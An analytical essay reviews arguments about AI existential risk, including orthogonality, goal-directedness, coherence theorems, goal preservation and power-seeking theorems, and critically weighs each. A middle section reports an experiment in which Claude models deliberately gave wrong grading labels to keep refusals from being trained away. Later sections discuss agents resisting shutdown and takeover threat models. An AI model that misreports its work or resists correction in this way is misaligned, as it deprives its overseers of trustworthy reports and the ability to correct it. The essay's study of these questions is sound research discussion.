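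Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom understands it but deny that it supports his conclusion. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two, from general intelligence like that of humans but greater, to only skill at finding means to a given end.

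Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it threatens nobody because it only evaluates moves on the board. The dangerous chess program in stories about AI risk calculates that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply, which requires it to step outside the game as a general would. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also question the goal of winning, since a human player can step back and decide to let a child win, or to leave the game for something more important.

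Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary improvement on a program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the line isn't arbitrary, because an AI needs a standard to judge by. When it compares two means, the standard is its final goal. When it asks whether to protect ecosystems instead of making paperclips, the standard is still its present goal, so switching would usually be a mistake. But it would switch if doing so served that goal. He imagines a stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it will take up ecosystem preservation. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy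 it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom had described a milder case, in which an agent makes itself truly value keeping its promises and lets others check this so that they will deal with it.

Häggström also points out that greater intelligence makes false claims harder to accept, so a superintelligence would be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on Müller and Cannon's forbidden list is that killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this is false when the number of wins stays the same. Other thoughts on the list are facts, such as that world domination might cause suffering. Defenders can accept that an AI would know this, because they claim it wouldn't care.

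The charge of equivocation therefore fails. To endanger people, an AI needs to be good enough at choosing means, in a wide enough range of situations, to defeat them, but it doesn't need a tendency to revise its final goal. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with very capable means-end reasoning could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

The critics are more convincing when they observe that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung suggests in reply that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That would make love and justice mere means to eating and breathing, which is hard to believe. His other answer, that humans and AIs may differ, is easier to defend but doesn't establish what AIs will be like. Häggström's mechanism assumes an agent that already judges everything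 by one fixed goal. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that it would then never have been a paperclip maximiser, which he concedes is a bit circular. His answer shows what an agent with a fixed final goal would do, but not whether real AI systems would have such goals.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Neil Chilson objects in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that this definition builds their conclusion into their premise, because any sufficiently intelligent system then shapes the world by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic.

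Chilson is right that a definition can't tell us what anyone will build. But skill at steering doesn't determine what a system steers toward, so the definition assumes agency without assuming alien goals. Chilson also says that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan are traditional, readable code. This poorly describes systems whose makers use reinforcement learning to shape the language model's own behavior. His other example is markets, which predict and steer, which nobody fully controls, and which have made people rich. But prices respond to what buyers and sellers want, so a market is a bad example of a powerful system with goals unlike ours.

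### Did knowledge and values evolve together?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues from biology that intelligence and values are inseparable. What a species learned depended on what it needed to survive, so animals did not collect neutral facts first and form preferences about them later. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before swallowing it, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and filter out most other things.

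Heylighen, who works at the Free University of Brussels, thinks that any real-world intelligence needs values to give it a sense of what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and life offers far more options than chess. An AI that tried to examine every route to more paperclips would never start making them.

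Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values and knowledge from the same texts. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will suggest machinery and cheap materials, and he puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

Heylighen's chess example undermines his argument. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves, yet they beat the best human players while pursuing nothing except a win, because rules of thumb about which positions look promising are enough. A paperclip maximiser would also need to know what is relevant, but it could judge relevance by what helps to make paperclips. Heylighen's numbers are evidence against a machine that computes the single best plan, but a machine whose plans were merely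 better than ours could still be very dangerous.

Zero is also too low an estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have alien goals. Heylighen himself says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, and that users may get round this training. Models would not need this training if knowledge automatically made them behave decently. The values that evolved alongside intelligence were also not all kind. Heylighen traces wars and coups to a drive for dominance that natural selection produced, and he expects AI to be harmless partly because it lacks that drive.

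Heylighen had raised a related doubt years earlier, suggesting that a lack of values might slow down an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, which an AI could have too. This answer also applies in part to Heylighen's newer argument, because if values come from the way a system develops, a system that develops differently could have different values.

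So the biological argument does not refute the modest claim. Heylighen calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. He predicts that if a company forced a model to pursue a single goal, the model would be less creative and less intelligent, which would make *L* greater than 1. But this prediction is about performance, and it needs support from experiments more than from evolutionary history.

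His argument does make human-like goals more likely for AI that learns from people. In 2012, Bostrom allowed that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though he warned that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Language models instead learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a possible source of human values that a machine built from scratch to count grains of sand would lack. A model can describe those values without acting on them, so how much it inherits depends on how it is trained.

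## Must a capable AI have stable goals of its own?

The values an AI picks up from human writing matter only if it pursues goals at all, and some reviewers think Yudkowsky and Soares never show that it would. The newsletter Changing Lanes published the most detailed version of this complaint. Its reviewer reads the 2025 book as an argument that fails if any step fails, and he thinks the weakest step is the third chapter, "Learning to Want". In about 2,500 words, that chapter has to show that an AI trained for general skills must come to want things, and want them enough to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it.

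The chapter's main example is a robotaxi that has to drive from city hall to the airport. Engineers could train it to go south, join the highway, drive west and then turn north. Those directions work in Toronto but fail in Los Angeles. A better system would build a model of whatever city it is in and use the model to plan a route. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anything so adaptable must want to reach its destination. He replies that the taxi goes round a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input.

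This objection is half right, but the chess program does want to win in the defenders' thin sense of "want". They claim that training for success selects systems that act as if they want things, because those systems succeed more often. For example, a self-driving taxi that stopped at the first closed road would score badly in training, and gradient descent would change it.

But the taxi pursues a destination only until the trip ends. It will take the next passenger in the opposite direction, and it does nothing to stop engineers from updating its maps. The argument for alien goals requires an AI that keeps its goals from one task to the next and defends them, and the robotaxi example doesn't show that training for success would produce one. The argument is stronger for a project that takes years, such as curing ageing, where people who interfere would be among the obstacles.

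### Could a superintelligence just answer questions?

A second review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds the same gap but is more sympathetic to the book. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep people alive would end humanity, but objects that the book assumes, with hardly any argument, that nobody could soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly and has no further goals. The reviewer also looked for the missing argument in the online notes and came away exasperated. The reviewer thinks most intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares comes from people who expect companies to build a much better ChatGPT and who don't imagine that anyone could outwit a hostile machine.

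*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses an alternative from Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s. In his model, superintelligence could take the form of many separate services, with no single agent pursuing a plan of its own. One service might design drugs and another might check the designs.

The Argument also gives the best reason to doubt that developers will stop there. An AI may have to plan research, carry it out and deal with errors just to answer a hard question. Companies want AI employees that can do everything human employees do, and are spending billions of dollars to get them. Christian Tarsney makes the same point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks it is far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI *must* be an agent, but that people will probably choose to build agents, because a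 system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

This supports step 1 better than the claim that intelligence and wanting are inseparable. It also makes the conclusion depend on what people decide to build. If a very capable system that only answers questions is possible, a government could in principle allow it and ban the agent.

### An experiment that changed a reviewer's mind

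The Changing Lanes reviewer added a qualification when he republished his piece in 2026. A new experiment suggested to him that some models act based on the consequences they anticipate. He called this "not yet a goal" but a gesture towards one.

The experiment comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues that Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers asked AI models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions concerned experiments designed to cause distress in AI systems, and others concerned the surveillance of citizens. The graders had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", depending on whether Claude had done what its operator asked. Claude had refused every time, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

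The researchers then varied what they told the graders about how the labels would be used. In the standard version, "non-compliant" transcripts would be used as negative examples to train future models not to refuse in this way. In the reversed version, "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts under the standard version and in 3.3% under the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%. In some of their reasoning, the models wrote that the transcript showed a refusal but that an honest label would train away behaviour worth keeping.

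The reviewer presents the 74% and 3% figures as if they applied to the models generally, but they are for Opus 4.8 alone. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the standard version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking because they chose transcripts about matters Claude models tend to care about. Another company's models might bend the rules over other matters.

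The experiment is good evidence that the models want things in the defenders' thin sense, because a simple classifier would have given the same label whatever happened to it afterwards. Having only two bad answers to choose from doesn't fully explain the wrong labels. When the researchers added an option to decline, Opus 4.8 usually took it, but still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. The preference also reappeared in separate calls, which suggests a lasting disposition.

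This behavior was fairly easy to correct, though. When the researchers specified that a refusal counts as non-compliant even if the reasons for it are ethical, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Many people also share the goal the models were protecting, which was to refuse to help with mass surveillance or with causing distress. The result supports step 1 of the argument for alien goals, but it doesn't suggest that the goals are alien.

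### Does a will to survive come only from evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have long objected that people who fear AI are projecting animal drives onto it. In their view, natural selection favoured creatures that struggled to stay alive and to dominate their rivals, but a machine has no such history, so it has no reason to mind being switched off. The biologist Preston Estep has made a similar argument, as has Heylighen, who is confident that AI would lack a drive for dominance.

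Defenders reply that their prediction never depended on such drives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates Omohundro's reasoning that in nearly every future where a system achieves its goal, it is still running when it does so. The system can therefore have a reason to keep running without valuing life. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

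The reply is correct about survival, but it covers less than it seems to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that agents usually have several goals, and what helps with one may not help with the whole set. A robot might want to fetch coffee but want even more to stop when its owner tells it to. Resisting the off switch would let it fetch the coffee but defeat the stronger desire. Nobody can predict that the robot will resist without knowing what else it wants and how much.

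Pinker and LeCun's objection that AI need not have a survival drive, because it did not evolve, may not hold for language models. These models learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, and could pick up a fear of death from it. They would then have a very human survival drive that originated in evolution.

### Money pumps

Some defenders have tried to avoid any assumptions about training. They argue from decision theory that every sufficiently capable agent will have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would leave it worse off.

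Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It will pay a dollar to trade any fruit for one it likes better. It starts with an apple and $100.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and $1 | Cherry | $99 |
| 2 | Cherry and $1 | Banana | $98 |
| 3 | Banana and $1 | Apple | $97 |

The agent now has the apple it started with and three dollars less, although it preferred making each trade to not making it. Someone could repeat the cycle until the agent's money was nearly gone. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

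An expected utility maximiser can't fall into this trap. It gives every outcome a number, called a utility, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If utility were simply money, a coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. An agent that ranks fruit by utility can't prefer each fruit to the next and the last to the first, because the last fruit's utility would have to be both lower and higher than the first's.

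Yudkowsky generalised from such cases in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The resulting argument has three steps:

1. According to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not choose dominated strategies.
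3. So they will act like expected utility maximisers.

Defenders have often gone on to infer that such AIs would seek resources and resist changes to their goals.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for the argument's first step supports it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
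|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It does not mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs and put no limits on preferences |
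| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under suitable probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

The four axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem apply to lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. *X* ≽ *Y* means that *X* is at least as preferred as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means that *X* is strictly preferred to *Y*.

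- **Completeness:** for any *X* and *Y*, either *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*.
- **Transitivity:** if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- **Independence:** if *X* ≻ *Y*, then mixing both with the same chance of *Z* leaves the preference as it was.
- **Continuity:** if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, which an agent can violate even though it always has to choose something. There are two ways to have no preference. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, so an extra dollar in either pot would decide the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness,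 so it can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

This agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Without that rule, it could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Unlike the agent with the fruit, it has no preference that pushes it into either trade. If it follows the rule, then after giving up the egg and the dollar it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against a preference to follow this rule, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can think ahead.

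Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Thornley in the comments. Shah gave a short theorem that derives a kind of transitivity from the absence of money pumps, and concluded that coherence theorems do exist. Thornley replied that this theorem rules out only circular preferences, which falls far short of showing that an agent must maximise expected utility. Shah pointed out that his own model assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every possible swap. He thought Thornley was unfair to writers who had left a technical condition out of a plain-English summary.

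Shah and Thornley agreed that coherence alone can't make the case for AI risk. Shah had argued earlier that no coherence argument forces an agent to have preferences in the first place. He thinks a case for AI risk must separately explain why an AI would be goal-directed, and that there are plausible explanations that don't rely on coherence.

### Consistent about what?

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales raises a more basic difficulty: an outside observer can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, by inventing a utility function that gives a high value to whatever the agent did and none to anything else. For example, the agent that paid three dollars to get its apple back could have valued a cherry most at one o'clock, a banana most at two and an apple most at three. On that description, it got what it wanted every time.

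To predict anything, a theorist has to assume something about which utility functions an AI is likely to have. But this is already an assumption about the AI's goals, which the argument was supposed to help predict. A perfectly coherent AI could want to make paperclips or to do as its owners ask and shut down on request.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every money pump. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member is consistent, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. People who exploit others mostly use lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Making an AI perfectly consistent also takes effort that developers could spend teaching it to spot fraud. Deciding by the full theory can also take an impossible amount of computation.

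Defenders had already made a weaker claim that survives these objections. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that these arguments describe a pressure on agents, even if they don't prove where agents end up. This seems right for circular preferences. An agent that notices it is paying three dollars to end up with what it started with has a reason to change its preferences. Bales similarly allows that training may push AI towards consistency, especially in situations it meets often. It is much less clear that anything pushes an agent to close its preferential gaps, since Thornley's rule already protects it from such losses. An AI with a preferential gap between staying on and being switched off might not accept even a small loss to stay on.

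### Would an AI protect its goals?

An agent could have consistent preferences now and different ones next year. To show that its goals would be stable, defenders of the argument rely on Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its final goals from change. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, also finds a bias towards preserving desires, although Gallow is sceptical of other parts of the instrumental convergence thesis.

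By the same reasoning, an AI sometimes has grounds to change its goals, as Bostrom's agent did when it made itself value keeping promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI surrounded by rivals might also rewrite its goals to bargain better or to resist blackmail. They suggest that in a very competitive world, AIs might converge on nearly the same goals, those best suited to influencing other agents. So an AI's original goals might not last, but this gives no reason to expect that the new ones would be kinder.

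In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticize Bostrom's argument directly. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable steps towards one's goals) from ends-rationality (choosing goals for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality, which an agent violates by failing to take a step that one of its goals requires. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to take the step, so they argue that it never makes a mistake about means.

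In the LessWrong discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic tests this with one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. Southan and his co-authors think she makes no mistake by leaving the button unpressed, because she paints on the first day and has no goal to fail at on the second. The critic answers that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one.

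The paper addresses this reply. It accepts that agents should normally secure the means they will need later, but makes an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because nobody can fail at a goal they no longer have. The critic's position seems stronger. An agent is irrational about means if it does not take the necessary steps, whether or not this leads to a failure that anyone minds. Someone who wants a blue wall wants the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid having an unfulfilled wish about it.

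Other commenters put the disagreement into symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ the agent's present values, and *V*ₜ the values it will have at time *t*. The agent could maximise either of these:

E[Σₜ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)]  or  E[Σₜ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

Imagine an AI that makes ten paperclips today and can either keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or switch to valuing cakes and make ten of those. If it judges both days by its present values, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by that day's values, both options score 20 and it has no reason to prefer either. But an AI of this second kind would have the odd weakness of adopting whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, given the chance.

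Southan denies that his argument assumes such an agent, and he narrows the claim in his replies. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. He claims only that an agent can give up a goal without violating means-rationality, and says he is not predicting that any AI would do so. When a commenter suggested that AIs will probably care about their goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and so would refuse a pill that made them want to kill, Southan called this plausible. But he added that this argument relies on the AI resembling minds we already know, so it no longer covers every possible rational agent.

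Given that concession, Bostrom's prediction still holds for any AI that judges the future by its present values, but rationality alone doesn't show that AIs will do this, so training has to make them do it. Developers would much prefer an AI that lets them correct its goals, but according to one commenter, nobody has yet found a satisfying formal description of an agent that is indifferent to such changes. The grading experiment suggests that some current models are not indifferent. One passage of Opus 4.8's reasoning contained the objection that an honest label would amount to "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did".

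## Do most possible goals lead an agent to seek power?

An AI could keep an odd goal forever and still be harmless if it left everyone alone. Defenders of the argument use step 5 to rule this out. They say an AI will seek power as a means to whatever goal it has, so people can predict that it will be dangerous without knowing its goal. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to express this idea mathematically. Parts of it hold up well, but those parts are weaker than the claim the argument needs.

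### Three claims about power

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims: that having things such as resources would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. He says that being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, you need to know what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do.

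Some people have told Gallow that these costs will be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. This is a good reply about time, since an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may count every second spent on anything else as a cost. It is weaker about failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed at most things it tries, whatever it wants.

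Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims and adds a third, that agents would take enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe requires this third claim, but an agent that pursues power may want only a little. His examples, which are about money, show how much the claims differ.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it says about AI | A similar claim about people |
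|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help most agents to reach their goals | Most people could use more money |
| Goal pursuit | Most agents will try to gain some power | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Most agents will try to gain so much power that humanity permanently loses its own | Most people would rob a bank, or take over the world, if they could get away with it |

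Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people find world domination rather unappealing, even setting aside how difficult it would be.

Defenders can answer that an AI with alien goals would lack the concerns that restrain Thorstad. That seems right, but Bostrom offered instrumental convergence as a way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals. If the prediction works only for agents without such concerns, then step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4 to show first that an AI would lack them.

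### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the thesis on terms that favour its defenders. He grants that a superintelligence would have desires and that, without careful design, people should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He also assumes the superintelligence, which he calls Sia, is perfectly rational.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, including what Sia herself does. Each world has a score, which is higher the more Sia would like that world, and she maximises expected utility with these scores as the utilities. Gallow draws the scores at random, under three conditions meant to express complete ignorance about what she wants.

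- Every world has the same expected score, so no world has a head start.
- A score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- Learning her scores for some worlds tells us nothing about her scores for the others.

For a single choice between any two acts, he proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if the choice is between seizing the world's resources and dancing the Macarena. Some goals even give Sia a reason not to gather resources. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building advanced technology first would delay the milk.

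Once there are three or more options, Sia is slightly more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is sure to lead to a particular world, and two others are coin tosses, each between two further worlds. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two worlds' scores, which are unrelated, and averages tend to fall near the middle. A single score is more often very high or very low, so the sure thing is more often the best option (and more often the worst). If every world's score is drawn from the same bell curve, Sia picks the sure thing about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

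Gallow sees little reason to think this bias favours power. Nobody can fully predict the results of inventing new technology or making oneself cleverer, so the bias may count against both. A world without people might be easier to predict, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back.

Sia shows two more biases when she makes several choices in a row. She is more likely than not to preserve her present desires, as Bostrom expected, and she tends to prefer choices that leave her more choices later. Gallow illustrates the second tendency with a game in which Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She waits on the first day unless today's prize is better than every later one. If there are ten prizes and no reason to expect her to like one more than another, the chance that she takes the first is only one in ten.

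Gallow gets this result for two kinds of planner. One chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and most of the available plans begin with waiting. The other decides again each day by comparing today's prize with the best prize still to come. He concludes that the thesis contains a little truth but is mostly false. He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either.

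### Nine plans that start the same way

When Gallow put a draft online, a commenter objected that his result about single choices is irrelevant. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later choices, which a model with only one choice doesn't include.

A simple case brings out the objection. Suppose there are ten outcomes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite. She can have one of them at once, but the other nine require a tool, which she has to get first. There are ten complete plans, one for each outcome, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being best. If you compare any two of them, neither is favoured, just as Gallow proved. But nine of the plans begin with the same step:

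P(Sia gets the tool) = 9 × 1/10 = 9/10

So an observer who knows nothing about what Sia wants can still be 90% sure of what she will do first. Gallow's result gives complete plans equal odds, but that doesn't imply equal odds for their first steps.

But the objection doesn't refute Gallow, because the case has the same structure as his game with the prizes. Waiting in the game corresponds to getting the tool, and the bias towards having more choices that he describes predicts the same 9 in 10. He and the commenter disagree about how often real decisions look like this. In the example, nine outcomes require the tool, and Sia gives up nothing to get it. If nine outcomes were available immediately and only one required the tool, the chance that Sia gets the tool would fall to 1 in 10.

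Gallow also denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve pulling the trigger at least once, so, other things being equal, she will probably pull it.

This example makes his third condition look doubtful. Sia plays because she treats stopping safely after zero, one or two rounds as different worlds, scores each independently, and may value one of them highly. Someone who cared about what they would do with the rest of their life would see hardly any difference between these worlds and would take the safe option at once.

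The commenter also raised a harder case that depends on the same condition. In it, a technology gives Sia no extra actions but makes each action change the world more. Under Gallow's conditions this doesn't attract her, because she can reach just as many worlds without it and each world's score is independent of the others. But an agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips will presumably also like a world with one fewer, and far prefer both to a world with ten. Such an agent would value the technology because it takes her further from where she is now. Asked about a case of this kind, Gallow said he didn't know which way the biases would go.

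The reply to Gallow partly succeeds. He had already allowed for the simple version, but his wider conclusion, that resources and technology are not convergent goals, depends on assuming that an agent's desires give similar worlds unrelated scores. It is hard to see why training would produce such desires.

### Two rooms and an off switch

The best-known theorem on the subject comes from machine learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to settle whether people who expect AI to seek power are merely imagining that machines resemble humans. They published it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and several later theorems build on it.

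Their agent moves between a limited number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent wants the largest total, with later rewards counting for a little less. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. E means the average over the possible rewards.

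The paper's small example has a starting point with three ways out, and no way back to it.

- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The left room has two positions. The agent can stay in one of them for as long as it likes, but from the other it has to step back.
- The right room also has two positions, and the agent can stay in either.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A position in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher. The left-hand position where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the right room is its best choice for about 47% of the possible rewards, the left room for 29%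 and shutdown for 24%.

The theorem doesn't assume that the rewards are random numbers of this sort. If a set of rewards makes the left room better than the right one, swapping the rewards of matching positions in the two rooms lets the agent do at least as well on the right as it previously could on the left, because it can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left. So every arrangement that favours the left room has a partner that favours the right room, and some arrangements that favour the right have no such partner. The same reasoning shows that either room beats shutdown for most arrangements, where "most" means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states.

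The imbalance grows with the number of options. If an agent could settle in any of 99 other states, and the rewards were random as before, shutdown would be best only 1% of the time. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically able. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

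These results apply to optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given set of rewards. Trained systems are not optimal, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to them for later work. In a footnote to the revised paper, they also note that they assume an agent's goals match its reward function. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not always. Defenders of the argument for alien goals should be especially wary of this assumption, since they think that training on a reward usually gives an AI some other goal.

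### Dreamland

Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it supports catastrophic goal pursuit. He objects, among other things, that it concerns the wrong premise. If an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't just turn it off, but not why it would be trying to disempower them. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to reach one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save whales.

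He is right that the theorem doesn't predict a takeover. But resistance to shutdown matters even without one. People who can't switch off an AI with slightly wrong goals may not be able to correct it either, and the defenders' case depends heavily on the claim that mistakes will be impossible to fix.

In one of his objections, he replaces the example's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. Each state consists of a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. With a thousand states in Dreamland and random rewards as before, the agent would choose it more than 99% of the time.

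If defenders accept this result, telling AI systems about Dreamland would easily remove the danger. If they reject it, they will presumably say that a sensible agent would see that counting 400 sheep is much like counting 401 and treat all of Dreamland as one rather dull outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer. But anyone who gives it has stopped counting states, which is how the theorem made shutdown look unattractive.

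This is a serious problem for the theorem, similar to the one with Gallow's third condition. Both models treat every state as equally different from every other, so the results depend on how finely someone divides up the world. Allowing similar outcomes to have similar value makes Dreamland less attractive to an agent, but it also makes shutdown less attractive to an agent that cares about things in the outside world that it could still change. Which effect matters depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorem was meant to avoid that question.

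Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled versions of an agent's values are relevant only if she could easily have ended up with one of them, for example if her training had gone slightly differently. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3, each position in the left room 2 and each position in the right room 1. Most ways of shuffling these values would lead her into one of the rooms, but she acts on the values she has, so she will shut herself down.

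He compares this with meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that his values aren't swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one.

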